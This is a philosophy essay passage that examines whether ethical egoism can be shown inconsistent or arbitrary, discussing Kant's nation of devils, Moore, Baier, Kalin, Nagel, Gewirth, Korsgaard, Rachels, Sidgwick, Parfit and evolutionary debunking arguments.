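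John Rawls has his parties choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they are rich or poor, strong or weak. The strong man can no longer favour general selfishness because it would suit people like him, since he doesn't know that he is strong. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), lets people know who they are but asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. Confused clients could reasonably reject a principle that allowed solicitors to rob them, since losing decent care in old age is a far more serious objection than losing an illegal profit. This is true even if they are too confused to object, because Scanlon's test depends on their grounds for objecting rather than their power to do so.

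Contractarians object that this assumes what it needs to prove. A robber might say, "I reject any rule against robbing the weak, because it would cost me money." Scanlon can call the rejection unreasonable only if the victim's losses already count against the robber's gains. Similarly, someone who knows he is strong has no self-interested reason to step behind Rawls's veil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some feminists prefer contractarianism for a similar reason, because it can condemn exploitation without first assuming that everyone has intrinsic value. Contractualists also have to say how far this assumption extends. If they argue that nobody could reasonably reject equal premiums for disability insurance, they need to explain why the same argument doesn't require compensation for every kind of bad luck.

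The charge is accurate, and Kant came close to admitting it. After stating his test, he says that he has not yet proved that any categorical imperative exists. In the last part of the *Groundwork* he tries to base one on freedom of the will, but in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he treats our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that he neither can nor needs to derive from anything else.

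Whether it is a fault to start from the importance of other people depends on what a moral theory has to prove, and to whom. Contractualists claim to explain what is wrong with robbing people, not to convert a robber who cares about nobody. For that purpose, it seems entirely proper to start from the importance of the people he robs. The contractarian's starting point is less controversial, because hardly anybody doubts that a person has some reason to look after himself. But ethical egoism needs the further claim that nobody has any other basic reason to act, which is at least as controversial as respect for persons.

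### A nation of devils

Kant thought self-interest had a use in politics. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), published ten years after the *Groundwork*, he considered the view that only angels could maintain a just republic, and answered that even a race of devils could organise a state, provided they could think. Each devil wants general laws for his own protection but is secretly inclined to exempt himself. The problem is to design a constitution under which their selfish aims check one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no such aims. Kant thought this must be possible because it requires knowing how to set people's interests against each other, not how to make people morally better.

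Kant's constitution for a nation of devils is Hobbes's project with safeguards against the sovereign. Kant wants different people to make the laws and carry them out, and he wants the citizens, who will have to fight and pay, to decide whether to go to war. He says a ruler who owns his state can start a war as if it were a pleasure party, since he gives up none of his banquets or hunting. Under Kant's constitution, a devil who held office would face other devils who gained by stopping him.

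The constitution controls only the devils' public conduct, though, and they keep their secret inclination to exempt themselves from the law. A devil who found three confused clients with no relatives would rob them. Nor would the constitution restrain the devils' dealings with weaker peoples outside the state, unless those dealings harmed the devils themselves. Kant knew how profitable states expected such dealings to be. He attacks the European trading powers for treating the inhabitants of the lands they reached "as nothing", and remarks that their trading companies were in any case close to collapse. Financial failure would give intelligent devils a reason to give up only the colonies that lost money.

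Kant says that such a state can force a man to be a good citizen even if he is not morally good. He had some hope that good citizenship might lead to morality, since he expected a people's moral culture to grow out of a good constitution rather than the reverse. But he still distinguished them. He thought experience often refutes the saying that honesty is the best policy, but that nothing could refute the claim that honesty is better than any policy. The devils have reason to accept the first claim wherever their constitution makes it true, but they have no reason to accept the second.

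## Whether the egoist can be shown to be inconsistent or arbitrary

One of Kant's devils who robs confused clients may be right about his own interest. Some philosophers argue that he is still mistaken, either because egoism contradicts itself or because anyone who cares about himself is committed to caring about others. If such an argument works, it applies even to a shielded agent, since it depends on what he already believes and not on what anyone could do to him.

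### Moore on "my own good"

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore argues that egoism contradicts itself. When I call something my own good, he says, only the thing itself, or my having it, can belong to me; its goodness can't. If my being happy is good, it is simply good, and everyone else has as much reason to aim at it as I have. So an egoist who calls his own happiness his sole ultimate end must mean that it is the only good thing there is. But he also holds that each other person's happiness is that person's sole ultimate end, so he must believe that many different things are each the only good thing, which Moore calls "an absolute contradiction".

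Moore needs the premise that only what is good absolutely, and not merely good for someone, can give anyone a reason to act. An egoist need not accept it. Sanford (2021) points out in *Discrediting Egoism* that the egoist takes each person's happiness to be good for that person and to be his only ultimate source of reasons, and this view is not contradictory.

C. D. Broad thought an egoist could agree with Moore that equally pleasant experiences are equally good, whoever has them. The egoist need only add that each person is properly concerned only with the good states of his own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some non-egoists also deny that people must always produce as much good as possible. A mother can feed her own child first without thinking that other children's meals are worth less.

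Gauthier rejects Moore's premise. He thinks reasons are what philosophers now call agent-relative. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it, and so need not be a reason for anyone else. Suppose that burying nuclear waste in the Antarctic, and not near Gauthier's home in Pittsburgh, would improve his chances of survival. On Moore's view, this gives everybody a reason to prefer the Antarctic. On Gauthier's view, it gives a reason to him and to anyone else whose own chances would improve, while a scientist in the Antarctic may have the opposite reason. Gauthier adds that if Moore were right, the standard theory of rational choice would fail along with egoism.

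This answers Moore, but it does little to support egoism. "He is my son" and "I promised him" are also agent-relative reasons, and neither is about the agent's own welfare. The rule against harm seems to give agent-relative reasons as well, since it forbids each person to kill one stranger even to stop somebody else from killing two. The egoist still has to show that all of a person's reasons come from his own interest. Sanford remarks that consistency does not count in a theory's favour, since it would be equally consistent to hold that everyone ought to make himself as miserable as possible.

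### Baier's two candidates

In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), the philosopher Kurt Baier imagined two presidential candidates, B and K, who would each gain from the other's death. According to ethical egoism, B ought to kill K, and K ought to stop him. Baier argues that this leads to a contradiction, because if K stops B, his act is both wrong, since it prevents B from doing his duty, and not wrong, since it is K's own duty.

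James Rachels identified the extra premise that preventing someone from doing his duty is always wrong. An egoist thinks it is wrong only if it is bad for the person doing it, so the egoist can say without contradiction that K acts rightly.

Richmond Campbell tried a tighter version of the argument in 1972, using the principle that if two people each ought to do something in the same situation, it must be possible for both to do it. B can't kill K while K prevents him, so on this principle it can't be true both that B ought to kill K and that K ought to prevent him.

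Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, considers this the most challenging of the many attempts to show that egoism is inconsistent, and answers it with a counterexample. Mel plans to climb a mountain. If he succeeds, his mother will give two million dollars to charity. His father, who worries about his safety, will give thirty million, but only if Nell stops Mel by taking vital equipment from his backpack, so Mel can't secure the larger gift by staying at home. Nell could easily take the equipment, but she isn't going to, and Mel knows this. On almost any moral theory, Mel ought to climb and Nell ought to stop him, yet they can't both succeed. So Campbell's principle is false. Tilley adds that the principle, if true, would also refute utilitarianism and many other familiar theories.

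These replies don't answer another of Baier's complaints. According to course notes from SIUE (Southern Illinois University Edwardsville), he thought that self-interest can't solve the problems that conflicts of interest create. An egoist can tell B to attack and K to defend himself, but he can only tell a judge who has to decide between them to favour whichever candidate will do more for the judge. Egoists reply that they never promised a neutral ranking of outcomes. That reply is consistent, but many people want a moral theory mainly for cases like this one.

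### Medlin, Kalin and the need for secrecy

In 1957 the Australian philosopher Brian Medlin argued that an egoist who urges everyone to look after only their own interests acts against his own principle, because listeners who follow his advice will do so at his expense. An egoist might answer that he enjoys preaching more than he will suffer from the results. Medlin thought little of a doctrine that a person could preach only in special circumstances.

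Medlin also argued that egoists have incompatible attitudes. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*, explains that Medlin took moral principles to express the speaker's wishes rather than to state facts. So if Brian says that everyone ought to look after himself regardless of others, he expresses a wish to do better than everyone else, and the same wish for Tom, Dick and Harry. Each wish comes with indifference to everyone else, so Brian both cares and doesn't care what happens to Tom.

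The argument depends on the premise that a person who thinks Tom ought to do something must want Tom to succeed. John Hospers replied in 1961 that Brian might only want each of them to try to win, like a spectator who enjoys a hard game. In "In Defense of Egoism" (1970), Jesse Kalin denied that the egoist has to want even this. A chess player can see that his opponent ought to put his king in check with her bishop, and still hope that she doesn't notice. In the same way, K can believe that B ought to kill him, hope that B doesn't realize it, and protect himself.

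Kalin's reply refutes the charge of inconsistency, but it also shows how much an egoist has to hide. A chess player can discuss the missed move after the game, but an egoist has to guard his views for as long as he deals with other people. It will usually be in his interest to praise honesty and condemn robbery in public, whatever he does in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he is unlikely to blame others for failing to follow egoism, or to justify himself to them by appealing to it. Suppose the police catch the solicitor who robbed three clients. He can truthfully say that the robberies were the best thing for him, but this gives his clients no reason to think the robberies justified. If his business partner then robs him, he can't say that the partner wronged him unless the theft was bad for the partner.

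Many philosophers think egoism is disqualified as a moral theory because its followers have to conceal it. People use morality to justify their conduct to one another and to settle disputes, and they can't do either with a principle they keep secret. Egoists can answer that utilitarians have a similar problem. Sidgwick admitted that on utilitarian grounds it might be right to do, or to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Burgess-Jackson (2012), in *Taking Egoism Seriously*, argues more generally that egoists can use every defence that utilitarians use. The parallel isn't exact, since a utilitarian keeps his secret for the general good, including the good of the people he deceives, while an egoist keeps it so that he can take advantage of them. But if the followers of a moral theory must be able to announce it, both theories have a difficulty.

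The egoist can avoid the dispute by becoming a rational egoist and dropping the word "morally". A claim about what a person has reason to do can be true even if nobody would gain by announcing it. Kalin in effect did this, since, as Tilley notes, he defined egoism in terms of what a person ought to do all things considered. But an egoist who wanted to derive the ordinary rule against harm then has to give up part of that aim, because he can still say that robbing people is usually unwise but can no longer explain why it is morally wrong.

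### Nagel on pain

Other arguments begin with the egoist's concern for himself and try to show that it commits him to concern for others. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel starts from physical pain. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. When I am in severe pain, I have a reason to stop it.
2. What gives me this reason is how the pain feels, and not the fact that it is mine.
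3. Your pain feels just as bad.
4. So there is a reason to stop your pain, and I have this reason as well as you.

If I have a reason to stop your pain, I surely also have a reason not to cause it. This reason would hold even if I could hurt you in secret, and the Athenians at Melos would have it as much as anyone weaker. It would cover anything that can suffer, including babies, animals and Hume's imaginary species of powerless creatures.

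The egoist can resist the argument at step 2. He agrees that pain gives a reason because of how it feels, but he thinks it gives that reason only to the person who feels it. Nagel answers that pain seems dreadful before the sufferer has any thought about whose it is. This is true to experience, but the reason could still belong only to the sufferer. A man running from a fire thinks about the fire and not about himself, yet only people near the fire have a reason to run from it.

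Nagel's defender therefore has to add that pain is bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to prevent it, which the egoist denies. The best support for this claim comes from particular cases. Suppose a man could end a stranger's agony by pressing a switch within reach, and would neither gain nor lose by doing so. On the egoist's view, the man has no reason to press it. Few people can believe this, but an egoist who does has not contradicted himself.

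Even if the egoist granted step 4, he would not yet have a rule against harm. A reason to reduce pain can favour hurting one person to spare two others. It also doesn't count against killing someone painlessly, or against stealing from a client who will never notice or suffer from the loss.

Nagel had compared other people with other times in an earlier book, *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Someone who expects to be in pain tomorrow has a reason to prevent it today, because he recognises that tomorrow is as real as today. Nagel thought he should likewise recognise that other people are as real as he is, and count their pain as giving him reasons. *Egoism and the Structure of Practical Reasoning* (1985), a dissertation at Brown University, used this approach against Kalin, arguing that the reasoning of Kalin's egoist lacks the objectivity Kalin himself required. An egoist can reply that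 he accepts that other people are real but doubts that this gives him a reason to help them.

### Gewirth on the needs of agents

Alan Gewirth, who taught at the University of Chicago, tried to draw a moral principle out of the bare fact that people act. The central argument of his *Reason and Morality* (1978) can be put in the first person:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as worth pursuing.
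2. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and some basic well-being, so I must regard these as goods I can't do without.
3. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to take them from me.
4. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

This argument would give the solicitor a reason not to rob his clients that has nothing to do with getting caught. He can't pursue any purpose, including robbery, without valuing his own freedom and well-being. If the argument works, he contradicts himself when he denies his clients the same protection. Like Kant's principle, it would cover everyone who acts for purposes, however weak, but it's unclear whether it would cover babies or people with advanced dementia.

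The egoist can object to step 3. He needs his freedom, wants others to respect it and will fight if they don't, but none of this amounts to claiming a right. Bernard Williams made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The "ought" in step 3 can mean two things. It may mean only that my interests require other people to leave me alone. In that case, step 5 means only that their interests require me to leave them alone, which an egoist can accept and still harm them. Or it may mean that other people have a reason to leave me alone for my sake. Then step 5 would follow, but the egoist never claimed this, because he thinks their reasons come only from their own interests.

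Gewirth replies that someone who doesn't claim the right has to accept that others may take away his freedom, which he can't do while regarding his freedom as indispensable. But K can believe that B has every reason to kill him and still resist with all his strength. Gewirth's defender has to show that when people demand to be left alone, they imply that others have a reason to comply. That seems true of most real demands. A man who shouts "You had no right to do that!" at a robber means more than that the robbery was bad for him. So the argument may well work against an egoist who resents what others do to him, but not against one who regards robbers as he regards bad weather.

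*Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) sets out a related, more recent argument by Michael Smith. Just as a good toaster toasts well, a good agent is good at knowing the world and at getting what he wants in it. These abilities conflict if, for example, he wants to keep believing something whatever the evidence. So an ideal agent also wants not to interfere with his own thinking, now or in the future. But he relies on other people, as well as on his future self, not to interfere. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for him to refrain from interfering with his future self but not with them.

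Davis notes that the move from oneself to others has long been controversial, and considers why an ideal agent would care about everybody and not just those near enough to affect him. An egoist can object at an earlier step: relying on other people's restraint gives him a reason to want it, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to show restraint himself. Similarly, a shopkeeper's wish for a police force doesn't by itself give him a reason not to rob his customers.

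### Korsgaard on sharing reasons

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), thinks the egoist goes wrong earlier, when he supposes that his reasons could be his alone. She first argues, following Kant, that anyone who acts for reasons has to value his own humanity, his capacity to choose purposes. Otherwise he would have no ground for treating his purposes as worth pursuing. An egoist can reply, as he would to Kant, that his humanity matters to him and other people's matters to them.

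Korsgaard replies by drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could understand. She thinks reasons, like the meanings of words, can exist only if people can share them. If I call out your name, you can't hear it as mere noise. Likewise, if I am tormenting you and you tell me to stop, I can ignore you, but I would be ignoring a reason and not just a sound. She then asks me to imagine someone tormenting me. I would resent it as well as dislike it, because I would think my humanity gave my tormentor a reason to stop. Since you are human too, I have the same reason to stop tormenting you. She thinks an animal's cry of pain can give us a reason in much the same way.

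The egoist can answer that "sharing" a reason may mean either understanding it or being bound by it. Kalin's chess player understands why his opponent should move her bishop, but this gives him no reason to help her do it. Wittgenstein's point suggests that other people must be able to understand my reasons. Agent-relative reasons meet that requirement, since anyone can understand the claim that each person has a reason to pursue his own good.

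Korsgaard's defender needs to add that nobody can fully recognise another person's reason without giving it some weight himself. Korsgaard supports this with the way people make decisions together. A student and a teacher trying to find a time to meet each treat the other's classes as a reason against a particular hour. But they both want the meeting, so an egoist would take account of the teacher's timetable too, much as he would a train's. A better example for Korsgaard is someone who moves his foot at once when a stranger on a bus says he is standing on hers. He seems to respond directly to her reason, without first working out what he might lose by ignoring it. Most people live this way, which makes egoism look like a strange account of ordinary reasoning, but it doesn't prove that a man who leaves his foot where it is has misunderstood her.

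### Whether egoism is arbitrary

In *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, Rachels concluded that the charge of arbitrariness comes closer to refuting egoism than any charge of contradiction. A racist divides people into groups and gives more weight to his own group's interests, although no difference between the groups justifies this. An egoist divides the world into himself and everybody else, and Rachels asks what makes him so special. Other people feel hunger and pain as he does. Rachels thinks that if the egoist's own needs give him a reason to act, other people's needs do too.

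An egoist may answer that a racist thinks one race matters more than the others, whereas he doesn't claim to matter more than anyone, because he thinks everyone ought to put themselves first. But a racist could likewise say that everyone ought to favour their own race. That principle treats all races alike, yet we would still ask why a person's race should decide whether we may rob him. The egoist has to explain why favouring oneself is different from favouring one's race.

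The egoist might answer the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to his preferences. If I like anchovies and hate broccoli, it isn't arbitrary for me to buy anchovies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems with this reply. Liking blue-eyed people doesn't justify giving them special treatment, so the egoist has to explain why preferring himself would justify special treatment for himself. And some people care more about others than about themselves, so the appeal to preferences would not give them a reason to be egoists.

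The appeal can also seem stronger than it is because every preference a person acts on is his own. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, separates whose desire it is from what the desire is for. If I want my neighbour to recover from her illness, the desire is mine, but it is about her. Moran thinks that since people pursue fame, revenge and twelve-tone music for their own sake, it would be arbitrary to deny that they can pursue someone else's good in the same way. This argument is mainly about motives, so a rational egoist can admit that people have such desires and call it irrational to act on them. Moran points out that the egoist then needs an argument about what is worth pursuing, and can't rely on observations of how people behave.

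The egoist's best-known reply comes from Sidgwick. He called the distinction between one person and another "real and fundamental", and concluded that each person is concerned with the quality of his own life in a way he isn't concerned with anyone else's. He didn't see how anybody could prove that this distinction should not determine a person's ultimate end. The reply has some plausibility. If someone explains that he favours the blue-eyed because they have blue eyes, we want to know why that matters. If he explains that he went to the dentist because it would make him better off, we usually don't ask why that matters.

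But Sidgwick's reply does little to help the egoist. Utilitarians agree that each of us has his own memories and feels his own toothache. They deny only that this settles what we have reason to do. Sidgwick may have meant that the individual and impartial points of view are natural ones to reason from, whereas the point of view of a family or a country is arbitrary. It is hard to see why, since each of us is a member of a family as well as an individual.

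Sidgwick did not think the reply established egoism alone, because he thought it equally reasonable to promote everyone's happiness. He held that only something like divine rewards and punishments could guarantee that the two aims never conflicted. Moore objected that if the two principles contradict each other, rewards and punishments cannot make them consistent. An egoist can give Moore the same answer as before, but Sidgwick's view is little help to the egoist because it allows people to sacrifice themselves for others.

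In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit points out a further weakness in egoism. Egoists think that a person should give up a small pleasure now for a better pension later, because it doesn't matter when a benefit comes. Suppose someone cares only about what he wants at present, and doesn't yet want a pension. If the egoist tells him that only the size of the benefit matters, this person can ask why it should matter who receives it. If the egoist says that reasons depend on whose benefit it is, he can ask why they shouldn't also depend on when he wants it. The egoist has to count all times equally but not all persons, and he needs an argument for treating them differently. He therefore can't present egoism as the default view until somebody proves that we owe something to others.

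Nagel relied on the same comparison between times and persons, but Parfit's use of it is more modest. His argument doesn't require the solicitor to care about his clients, because the solicitor could be just as consistent by giving up concern for his own old age instead.

A. C. Ewing's objection seems to me the most damaging, because it grants the egoist almost everything he claims. It allows that each person has special reasons to look after himself. But egoism also claims that he has no other basic reasons. On that view, the fact that a child will drown gives a passer-by no reason to pull her out unless saving her would somehow benefit him. An egoist can reply that this begs the question by assuming that there are other reasons. But every argument needs a starting point, and the claim that the child's life counts for something is more plausible than anything the egoist can offer against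 it.

Burgess-Jackson complains that textbooks use such cases unfairly. Fred Feldman, for example, thinks egoism is refuted because it would require a pension fund's treasurer to steal the money and sail to an island with no extradition treaty. Burgess-Jackson answers that the police might well catch the treasurer before he got there, and that utilitarians can dismiss far-fetched counterexamples without anyone declaring utilitarianism refuted. But the case of the drowning child is not far-fetched, and neither is that of a solicitor who steals from clients with no relatives.

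### The evolutionary argument

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that the fact that egoism seems true to us is no evidence for it, because believing that one ought to look after oneself would have helped our ancestors to survive and have children whether or not it was true. They argue that the belief that everyone's good matters equally gave our ancestors no such advantage, so its seeming true can still count in its favour.

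Roger Crisp objects that evolution would have favoured concern for relatives over egoism. A parent who dies to save three children can leave more descendants than one who lets them drown. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that egoism and concern for relatives recommend much the same conduct and that both are far from utilitarianism. But egoism conflicts sharply with concern for relatives when a parent has to choose between his own life and his children's.

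The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if evolution had favoured belief in egoism itself, we would expect many people to believe it, but very few do. There is little evidence on how many people believe it. In Sanford's anonymous survey of 64 undergraduates in introductory philosophy courses, 26.6% said that rational egoism was true and another 26.6% said that it might be. One small group of students can't show what people in general believe, but the result suggests that the view is less rare outside philosophy than within it.

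A bigger problem is that the argument may also undermine the belief that pain is bad, which both utilitarians and Nagel rely on. That belief, too, would have helped our ancestors survive whether or not it was true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that nobody needs this belief to avoid pain, because pain itself is enough to make people avoid it. But most people look after themselves without holding any theory about their reasons, so by the same reasoning belief in egoism gave our ancestors no advantage either.
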